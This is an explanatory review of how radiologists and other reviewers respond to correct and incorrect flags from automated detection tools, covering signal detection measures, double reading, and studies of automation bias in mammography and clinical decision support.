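# How human reviewers respond to automated flags, and what case-review training changes

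## How flag review works and how its errors are counted

In flag review, a person decides what to do about cases that an automated tool has marked as suspicious. The tool may be software that looks for cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), a prescribing system that warns of a dangerous dose, a scanner that outlines a possible weapon in a suitcase, or a program that scores user accounts for fraud. Its mark, score or alert is called a flag, and the person who accepts or rejects it is called the reviewer, or in radiology the reader. Flag review is worthwhile only if reviewers can tell correct flags from false ones and, where they also see unflagged cases, can catch what the tool missed. Researchers have measured both abilities most closely in breast screening.

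### One case and the four situations

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had eight British readers review screening mammograms with an early form of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious regions on the image. Each reader first examined the films without the software's marks and noted anything abnormal. The reader then opened the marks, re-examined each marked region, added any new findings and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests or invite her back for routine screening in three years.

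Either choice can be wrong. Further imaging, or sometimes a biopsy, reveals a needless recall fairly soon. But if a woman with cancer is wrongly reassured, nobody learns of the mistake until the cancer becomes apparent before her next appointment (an interval cancer) or is found at a later screen.

In any setting, the tool either flags a case or does not, and the case either contains a problem or does not. This gives four situations, each with its own possible error.

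| Situation | The case | The error open to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Problem, flagged | Rejecting the flag (a dismissed correct flag) |
| False alarm | No problem, flagged | Accepting the flag |
| Tool miss | Problem, not flagged | Passing the case as clear |
| Correct silence | No problem, not flagged | Calling a problem anyway |

A reviewer who accepts a false alarm, or passes a case with a problem the tool missed, is agreeing with the tool. If the reviewer's own examination would have led to a better answer, the error is automation bias. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not detect it, from commission errors, where a person wrongly follows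 the tool's recommendation. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

A reader who misses an unflagged cancer may have done their own examination and missed it because it was hard to detect. To attribute the miss to the lack of a flag, a researcher has to show that comparable people without the tool catch more of the same problems. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made that comparison with a control condition that had no alerts. Rejecting a correct flag is not automation bias, and a remedy that makes reviewers more distrustful could well produce more of these rejections.

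Gilbert and colleagues' counts show the four situations with real readers. The software had marked the films of 555 of the 861 women without cancer, and readers recalled 40 of those 555 (7%). They recalled 5 of the 306 without a mark (2%). Among the cancers, the software had marked the right place in 119 cases, and readers recalled 97 (82%). Where it had not, they recalled 29 of 193 (15%). The marks may partly explain these differences, but the regions that software marks often look odd to radiologists too. Also, doctors had diagnosed only 85 of the 315 cancers at the original screen in 1996. The others appeared later, some after the next screen in 1999, and the 1996 films may have shown little or no sign of them.

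The same data show why it matters whether a researcher counts cases or locations in an image. The tool marked something in about 65% of the cancer cases, but it marked the cancer itself in only 38%. In the other marked cases, it raised a false alarm and missed the cancer on the same set of films.

### Counting errors in 10,000 cases

Suppose that 60 of 10,000 cases contain a real problem. The prevalence, or share of all cases with a problem, is then 0.6%. This is realistic for breast screening, where *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that fewer than 1% of cases are cancers. Suppose also that the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a tool or reviewer identifies, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that they clear.

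The tool flags 54 of the 60 problems and misses 6. It clears 8,946 of the 9,940 problem-free cases and wrongly flags the other 994. Reviewers therefore face 1,048 flags, of which about 5% are correct. This share is the positive predictive value of a flag. It is low because problem-free cases outnumber problems by about 166 to 1, not because the tool has malfunctioned. At that ratio, wrongly flagging a tenth of the problem-free cases produces far more flags than catching nine tenths of the problems. If half of the cases contained a problem, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of 90%.

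If reviewers see only the flagged cases, and accept 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms, they find about 43 of the 60 problems and wrongly label about 50 other cases as problems. Tool and reviewers together have a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 99.5%. A little under half of the cases they label as problems are problems, compared with 5% of the cases the tool flags. Of the 17 problems they miss, reviewers dismissed 11 and the tool failed to flag 6. Better reviewing could recover the 11, but someone would have to look at the 8,952 unflagged cases to find the other 6.

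In this example, a reviewer who finds none of the problems has a slightly higher percentage of correct decisions than the conscientious reviewers just described, who find 43. A reviewer who rejects every flag without looking is right on 994 of 1,048 flagged cases, or 94.8%, while the conscientious reviewers are right on 94.2%.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates a reviewer's threshold from their discrimination, which the percentage combines. Each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Real problems arouse more on average, but their range overlaps with that of harmless cases, since some harmless shadows look alarming and some cancers look harmless. The threshold is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer calls a case a problem. Discrimination is how far apart the two ranges are. Reviewers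 can change their threshold at will, but they can't improve their discrimination just by deciding to.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer identifies, known in medicine as sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases that the reviewer calls problems, or one minus specificity. False alarms here are the reviewer's errors, whether or not the tool flagged the case. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell problems from non-problems, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means that the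 reviewer has a neutral threshold for calling a case a problem. A positive c means that the reviewer is cautious about doing so, and a negative c means that the reviewer does so readily. Psychologists often use "sensitivity" to mean d′ rather than the hit rate, which can confuse people who read both literatures.

The reviewers above, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on flagged cases, have a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49, and a c of 0.40. Suppose that after a course they accept 90% of the correct flags, but also 11.4% of the false alarms. They now find about five more problems, but wrongly accept about 113 flags, up from 50. Their d′ is still 2.49, and only c has changed, from 0.40 to −0.04. If they had reached 90% while still accepting only 5% of the false alarms, their d′ would have risen to 2.93, and one could say that they had become better at telling correct flags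 from false alarms.

If a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, a lower threshold that finds five more cancers may justify 64 extra recalls. But a manager might get the same result without a course, by telling readers to lower their threshold. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) tested such instructions by having five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms while aiming at different recall rates.

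Mistaking one kind of change for the other can lead to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' threshold changes, not because fatigue makes them worse at seeing faults. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar warning, using two hypothetical people who take a memory test. One is right 84% of the time and the other 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, and the second scores lower only because that person says yes more often.

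A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a reviewer at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) measures discrimination across all of them. If a reviewer is shown pairs of cases, one with a problem and one without, the AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the reviewer picks the one with the problem. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Where the assumptions behind d′ hold, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion. A d′ of 2.49 corresponds to an AUC of 0.96.

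Those assumptions are that suspicion is normally distributed for both kinds of case, with equal spread. When they fail, d′ can change even if the reviewer has only moved the threshold. This failure can be detected from graded ratings but not from yes-or-no decisions, because a six-grade scale gives five points on the ROC curve instead of one. Small changes in d′ from yes-or-no data therefore warrant some caution. The area under the ROC curve has a different drawback, because it includes thresholds that no working reader would use, such as recalling half of all women.

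### Double reading and arbitration

Automated flags are often added to a process in which two people already review each case. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, as the European standard, and a single reader as the norm in the United States. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England requires double reading. The first reader records an opinion, and the second then gives their own, with or without knowing the first. If both clear the mammogram, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. If both vote for recall, the woman is normally recalled, although a centre with a high recall rate may send those cases to arbitration as well.

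The second reader adds recalls, and the arbitrator reduces the total. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. According to Radiology Monthly's summary (2019), first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Adding everyone whom either reader wanted to recall raised this to 6.19%, and arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, below the first readers' own rate. The second reader alone called 627 of the 7,055 cancers found. In this service, then, the second reader and arbitration together added cancers and removed recalls, which a change of threshold alone cannot do.

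An arbitrator, like a reviewer who sees only flagged cases, cannot catch a case that was never referred. A cancer that both readers passed does not reach arbitration, which is why the NHS guidance states that the arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. The arbitrator can, however, lower sensitivity by overruling the one reader who correctly flagged a cancer.

The wider evidence points the same way but is less certain. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and put sensitivity at 83% for double reading with consensus or arbitration, against 75% for single reading, and specificity at 96% against 95%. The margins of error overlap widely, and all three studies date from when mammograms were read on film. The guidelines also cite four studies that together suggest double reading slightly increases recalls,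 though the estimate is compatible with no change. English arbitration may have been stricter than arbitration in those studies.

### Reader studies and field studies

Researchers measure reviewers in two main ways. In a reader study, they have several readers judge cases with known answers and compare conditions, such as with and without the tool. Because every reader sees the same cases, differences between conditions are easy to interpret. Cancers are so rare that a natural sample would need thousands of cases to contain a few dozen, so researchers use a test set enriched with cancers. In Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues' study, 20 of the 200 mammograms (10%) were abnormal.

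Enrichment doesn't change how sensitivity and specificity are defined, but it inflates positive predictive value, which rose from 5% to 90% for the invented tool. It may also change how people read. Observers miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, so a reader who sees cancer in one of every 10 cases may behave differently from one who sees it in one of every 150. Readers may also behave differently because nobody's health depends on their answers in a study. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) tested the difference by having nine experienced radiologists rate an enriched set that included mammograms they had read in the clinic. On average, they had done better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between radiologists. A reader study can therefore compare two conditions fairly and still give a wrong estimate of how well people perform in either.

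A field study observes readers in their ordinary work, so the prevalence of cancer and the consequences of decisions are real. But women whom readers clear do not have biopsies, so researchers have to wait for interval cancers to find out which cancers were missed. The studies that the European Commission pooled had waited one, two or three years. A longer wait reveals more missed cancers, which makes the same readers appear less sensitive. Partly for this reason, field studies often report measures that don't require the wait, such as cancers detected per 1,000 women, the recall rate and the positive predictive value of recall. Together, the detection and recall rates give some idea of discrimination and threshold. If both rise, readers may only have lowered their threshold. A lower threshold is a less likely explanation if readers detect more cancers without recalling more women.

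Some designs fall in between. Gilbert and colleagues used more than 10,000 mammograms from routine screening, so cancers were about as rare as in practice. But the films were years old, and no woman's care depended on the new reading. The researchers suggest that taking part may have made readers more vigilant or shifted their threshold.

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used a simulation that left out the reviewer's reaction to the AI system. It combined the recorded opinions of past first readers with the output of an AI system in place of the second reader. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the historical arbitration decision if there was one. If there was none, because both human readers had originally agreed, they used the original second reader's opinion, so the AI system's output did not change the result. This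 design can estimate what the combination would find if arbitrators decided as they had before, but it cannot show how they would decide after seeing the AI system's opinion.

### Older detection software and present AI tools

The reviewer's task is the same with both generations of tool: to judge a case that may contain a problem alongside an output that may be wrong. But the four possible situations arise at different rates. Gilbert and colleagues' software placed an average of about 2.5 false marks on each set of four films, and 64% of the women without cancer had at least one mark. It marked 94% of the cancers that doctors had found at the original screen. At those rates, the invented 10,000 cases would include about 6,400 false alarms and 56 correct flags, so fewer than one flagged case in a hundred would contain a cancer. For the invented tool with 90% specificity, about one flag in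 twenty is correct.

Readers who learned to dismiss marks that were almost always wrong may respond quite differently to a more selective tool, for better or worse, so results from the older software may not apply to current tools. The output has also changed. The older software marked places in an image, while the AI system in the multi-vendor evaluation produced a recommendation on whether to recall the woman, which can conflict more directly with the reader's own judgment. A tool's error rates also depend on its settings, not just its generation. Gilbert and colleagues' software was adjustable, and a stricter setting would have given readers fewer false alarms to dismiss but more missed cases to catch.

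## What reviewers do when the tool is wrong

### Cancers the tool misses

Mammogram readers miss more cancers when the tool they are using has missed them too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without help, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with an AI system from Lunit. The system scored regions of the breast for suspicion from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

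The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI system got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. With AI, the readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, while their median specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%.

In the invented 10,000 cases, the tool misses six of 60 problems. If reviewers looked at every case and their sensitivity on those six fell by as much as it did here, they would find about two fewer of them. Whether the tool does harm overall would depend on how many extra problems its 54 correct flags help reviewers find.

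### What the eye movements can explain

The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, according to the researchers' abstract. Their full paper in the journal Radiology, as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* places the shorter fixations on the missed cancers instead, but the researchers' own wording should take precedence.

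Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" of the fall in sensitivity, because readers fixated less often and for less time on cases with cancer. Only the claim that readers fixated less often matches the researchers' abstract. The fixation rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by 45% of its starting value. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases with no marks, the drop in fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation.

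Losing one fixation could still matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but an average over the whole case cannot show where the missing fixations would have been. A reader might never look at the cancer, might look at it without noticing anything odd, or might notice it and decide that it is harmless because the tool has not marked it. Only the first possibility would mean that the reader's search has become too narrow. To tell these apart, researchers would need to check whether a reader's eyes still rested on the cancers that the reader recalled alone but passed with AI.

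Radiologists can also read more accurately while searching less of the image. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region that contained the cancer, and their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This shift in attention helps readers when the tool marks the cancer but could lead them to miss a cancer that it doesn't mark, and averages over all cases combine the two effects.

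Some evidence suggests that trust also plays a part. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the tool's drawbacks had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning reduced it. The warning may have worked by making participants search harder, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of gaze. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they had changed only their confidence, which doesn't require another look at the image, they mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

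### Reading order and the enriched set

All the readers in Taib and colleagues' study read the cases first without AI and then with it, so the researchers cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the same cases again. In the second reading, readers recalled fewer of the cancers the AI had missed and fewer of the normal cases it had wrongly flagged. A higher threshold for recall in that reading would produce the same pattern.

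Treating the 14 missed cancers and the 14 false alarms as a single test gives a rough estimate of this shift. The threshold, c, rises from −0.68 to 0.00, while discrimination, d′, falls from −0.25 to −0.56. d′ is negative because of which cases were chosen. Even without AI, readers recalled more of these normal cases (79%) than of these cancers (71%), presumably because the normal cases looked suspicious and many of the cancers did not. The calculation also combines two medians, so it is weak evidence, but most of the change looks like a change of threshold.

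The AI could have caused that shift by reassuring readers about both groups of cases. According to the passage that Hall quotes, the readers' visual search changed only where the AI was wrong. This supports an effect of the AI over a general change between rounds, because general caution or familiarity should have affected the correctly flagged cases too. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would show how much the second reading contributed.

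In the enriched set, the tool's output was negative for 20 cases, and 14 of them contained cancer, so a reader would have done well to treat a negative output as a warning. In ordinary screening, a reader is right to take some reassurance from the lack of a flag. In the invented example, 6 of the 8,952 unflagged cases contain a problem, or about 0.07%, compared with 0.6% of all cases. Experienced readers probably brought that expectation to a test in which it misled them. The result shows that the lack of a flag strongly influences readers, but not that they give it too much weight in their daily work. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one company's software and that these readers had little experience of using AI.

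### Earlier studies of tool misses

Studies with different weaknesses have found effects in the same direction. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 mammograms with 30 cancers. An older program, R2 ImageChecker, had missed 20 of the cancers, either leaving the films unmarked or marking only other places. Twenty British readers who saw the program's output had an average sensitivity of only 52%. This was lower than the researchers had expected, and they could not tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cancers were simply hard to see. They therefore gave the same films, without the program's output, to 19 other readers, who found significantly more of the cancers.

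The gap was widest where the program had failed to mark the cancer. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, report that 21% of readers with the program indicated cancer in such cases, compared with 46% of those without it. Nobody read the films twice, so reading order cannot explain this difference. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the group with the program did worse despite having more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19).

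The 20 readers had used the program in an earlier trial, in which it missed roughly 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and the researchers designed the set to hide this so that readers would keep using the program as before. The readers' lower sensitivity may therefore be partly due to trust that was reasonable in the earlier trial. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that something similar could happen in clinics. Hall reports that she thinks even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might not notice when an update to the system or to the mammography machine changes the AI's performance.

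Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. In the last three sessions, the radiologists also saw output they believed came from AI systems. The researchers had chosen this output themselves and made it wrong on 12 images. They excluded one radiologist who had guessed part of the purpose. On the four cancers that the supposed AI called normal, the remaining five radiologists missed 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the output.

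Those percentages are estimates from a statistical model of only 20 readings per session. The session without AI also always came first, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. But in this experiment the radiologists both missed more cancers and wrongly called more normal images suspicious. If they had only changed their threshold for calling an image suspicious, one kind of error would have risen and the other fallen, so this experiment gives better evidence than that study that the AI's output misled them.

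*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) provides a further sign of the effect, though not in its main result. In the study, 19 Italian radiologists read 120 mammograms that the original readers had passed as negative, including 31 from women who developed cancer within the next two years. The radiologists read the set first alone and then, one or two weeks later, with a CAD program. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the recall rate for women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

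The researchers scored the readings so that the program could only add recalls. If a radiologist suspected cancer when reading alone but not when using the program, the case still counted as a recall, because the makers of CAD intended it to point out further places to check, not to overrule what a reader had already found. On the 16 cancers that the program did not mark, radiologists reported suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without it but in only 31 with it. In the main result, the program added 58 detections. If each lost suspicion had counted as a lost detection, the net gain would have been about 12, and sensitivity would have risen to around 34% instead of 42%. This is a rough estimate, since radiologists also change their minds between readings for other reasons. The 42% figure applies only in a service that requires readers to keep their first findings.

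### False alarms

Reviewers' responses to false alarms vary much more. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists recommended CT scans more often when the supposed AI wrongly labeled eight normal images abnormal (between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time) than when they read the same images alone (51.4%). Taib and colleagues' readers recalled fewer of the false-alarm cases with AI (61%) than without it (79%).

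The information people received from each tool may be part of the explanation. Bernstein and colleagues displayed the word "Abnormal" on the image, and the experimenter also read the result aloud. Taib and colleagues counted a case as a false alarm even if the AI had given it quite a low score. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three places, two with scores of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious region on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. A reader already worried about a shadow could well find a score of 35 reassuring. In cases like this, readers who seem to be resisting a false alarm may be following the tool's low score.

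The readers' starting points differed too. Taib and colleagues' readers already recalled 79% of the normal cases in question, so false alarms could not have raised that rate much, and any extra caution in the second round would have looked like resistance to the tool. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists had more room to move towards the tool's answer. They had also heard that each system's AUC exceeded 0.85, which may have made them trust the tool more.

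Bernstein and colleagues found no clear evidence that showing radiologists where to look helps them reject false alarms. In one session, a box marked the supposed abnormality. Radiologists followed 80.5% of the false alarms with the box and 86.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The box might be expected to help because readers can examine the marked place and reject it, whereas to correct a tool miss they have to search the whole image. The box was associated with fewer missed cancers (20.7%, against 33.0% without it), perhaps because it saved radiologists effort that they could spend on other images. The session with the box always came last, so the order of the sessions may also have affected these results.

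Recalls rose in Ciatto and colleagues' study, where the program marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer, but the rise does not establish that radiologists follow false alarms. The researchers' method of counting could add recalls but never remove them, so a radiologist whose judgment varied between the two readings would have raised the total even if the marks had no influence. Applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates gives a d′ of 0.50 without the program and 0.51 with it, while c falls from 0.71 to 0.45. On these figures, the radiologists recalled more women but were no better at telling cancers from other cases.

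This disagreement affects how manufacturers should set their tools. According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors give priority to reducing tool misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. That is sensible if readers do dismiss them, but if they respond as Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists did, a more sensitive setting will also lead to many needless follow-up tests. In either case, readers will need more time. Median reading time in the NHS study rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, and the researchers advise against changes that would increase the number of marks.

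### Whether the AI result stays on file

Bernstein and colleagues also varied what radiologists believed would happen to the AI result. They told the radiologists in one session that the result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. The AI output was the same in both sessions, neither session used boxes, and the order varied between radiologists. Radiologists followed 86.0% of the false alarms when they thought the result would be kept, compared with 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted. They also missed more of the cancers that the tool had labeled normal (33.0% against 26.7%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

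The researchers suggest that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI system if the disagreement will be recorded, because agreeing seems safer if a lawyer later examines the file. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Five radiologists each read eight false alarms, so the difference is about two readings out of 40. The participants also knew they were in a study and faced no real legal risk. In a clinic, fear of a lawsuit could make the effect larger, but it could also make radiologists more careful whether they agree or disagree with the AI.

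The result complicates the common proposal that people will rely less on automation if they feel accountable for their own decisions, which the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. A permanent record of the AI result might increase that reliance if radiologists feel that they must justify every disagreement with the tool but not every agreement.

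### Experience and skill

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the system some credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
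|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell much less among the very experienced radiologists, who had an average of more than 15 years' experience. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. This may help explain why false alarms did not mislead the NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience.

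However, the fall from about 80% to 20% exaggerates the harm from wrong advice. The first figure is for mammograms with right suggestions and the second is for mammograms with wrong ones, so the difference includes the help that radiologists got from the right suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly on their own, those suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design as strong in other respects, but advises against applying its figures to practice because the AI was simulated.

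A smaller study found a similar but weaker pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that researchers in Milan secretly moved 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. When six radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases, though less often when the system also displayed heatmaps. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

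In some situations, skilled readers may lose more from using the tool than less skilled readers do. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without R2 ImageChecker. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, without the program, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the program. With the program, the 44 less skilled readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the program had marked, while the six most skilled readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers.

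This may be consistent with the finding that experienced readers follow wrong advice less often. A tool can't cause a reader to miss a cancer they would have missed anyway. The best readers catch more of the hard cancers on their own, so wrong advice can make them miss more, even if they abandon a smaller share of their correct judgments. Experienced readers also aren't always skilled.

This result is tentative because the researchers chose the dividing lines between readers and between cancers after seeing the data, and only six people fall into the most skilled group. Some of those six may have scored unusually well without the program by luck, and their scores would then tend to be lower in another reading, whatever the program did. The researchers think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores and their sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the p-value was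 0.08, so this is only modest reassurance. The order of the readings was random, so the effect of reading a second time cannot explain the loss.

### Silence as reassurance

If wrong output misleads people, a system could withhold its output whenever it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this idea outside medical imaging in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients with severe breathing trouble, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition, and the clinician decided which to treat.

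The clinicians first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction, including the wrong ones. For the other 134, they replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm they understood that the message expressed no opinion either way. The results below cover only the conditions for which the prediction was wrong or the system would withhold it.

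| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who saw that the model had made no prediction left as many real conditions untreated as clinicians who saw its wrong predictions. General caution doesn't explain this well, because it should also have reduced needless treatments below the level without AI.

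Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed otherwise. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to other conditions. For example, a clinician who saw a high score for heart failure might have thought less about pneumonia, although a patient can have both. Similarly, a tool that marks a harmless spot on a mammogram and misses the cancer could distract the reader. A missing mark in breast screening is also more persuasive than a missing prediction was in this study, since an unmarked image usually means that the tool has examined it and found nothing.

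Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. Experience with these tools may teach people how much to infer when a tool shows no prediction. But the clinicians with that experience were also more often physicians, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. When the model withheld predictions, missed treatments rose by similar amounts among physicians (11 points) and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points), whose training is shorter. When the model showed its wrong predictions, accuracy fell more among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (18 points) than among the physicians (10 points).

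### Wrong advice from a colleague

These experiments compare AI advice with no advice, or wrong AI advice with right AI advice, so they can't show whether people defer to software more than they would to another person. Bernstein and colleagues relate their results to the appeal to authority, in which people let an authority sway their judgment. If a respected colleague had called the same radiographs normal, the radiologists might have missed just as many cancers.

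To separate the effect of wrong advice in general from the effect of automation, researchers would need to randomly assign readers to a group that believed its suggestions came from AI, a group that believed they came from a human colleague, or a group that received none. Both advised groups would see the same suggestions on the same cases, with the same wording and stated accuracy. On cases with wrong suggestions, the difference between the colleague group and the group without advice would measure the effect of wrong advice in general, and the difference between the AI group and the colleague group would measure what automation adds. For cases where the tool missed a finding, readers in the colleague group would have to believe that the colleague had examined the image and marked nothing, because otherwise the absence of a mark would carry no information.

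Even if automation had no effect of its own, replacing a colleague's advice with a tool's could change the pattern of errors. A tool that misses a certain kind of cancer will falsely reassure every reader who uses it, while colleagues differ in what they overlook.

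## Why reviewers dismiss correct flags

Reviewers can also err by rejecting a correct flag. This mistake is hard to count in ordinary screening because a rejected flag leads to no further tests. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, recorded what happened to several thousand flags in routine work. Its figures seem at first to show that radiologists distrust AI.

### What the Stockholm panel did with each flag

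Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined how AI affected cancer detection and false positives. Their March 2025 paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, reported how the panel's decisions varied with who had raised the flag.

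| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found (share of recalled) | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

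The panel recalled 4.6 women per 100 examinations that only the AI flagged and found cancer in 22% of those recalled, or 1.0 cancer per 100 examinations. It recalled 14.2 women per 100 examinations that only one radiologist flagged and found cancer in 3.4% of those recalled, or 0.5 per 100. The AI's flags therefore led to the detection of about twice as many cancers, with about a third as many recalls. The difference in cancers detected is based on 19 cancers versus 9 and could be due to chance, but the difference between 22% and 3.4% is too large for chance to explain.

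The pattern was the same when two readers agreed. The panel recalled 57% of the women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, and found 9 cancers. It recalled only 39% of the women whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged, and found 61 cancers.

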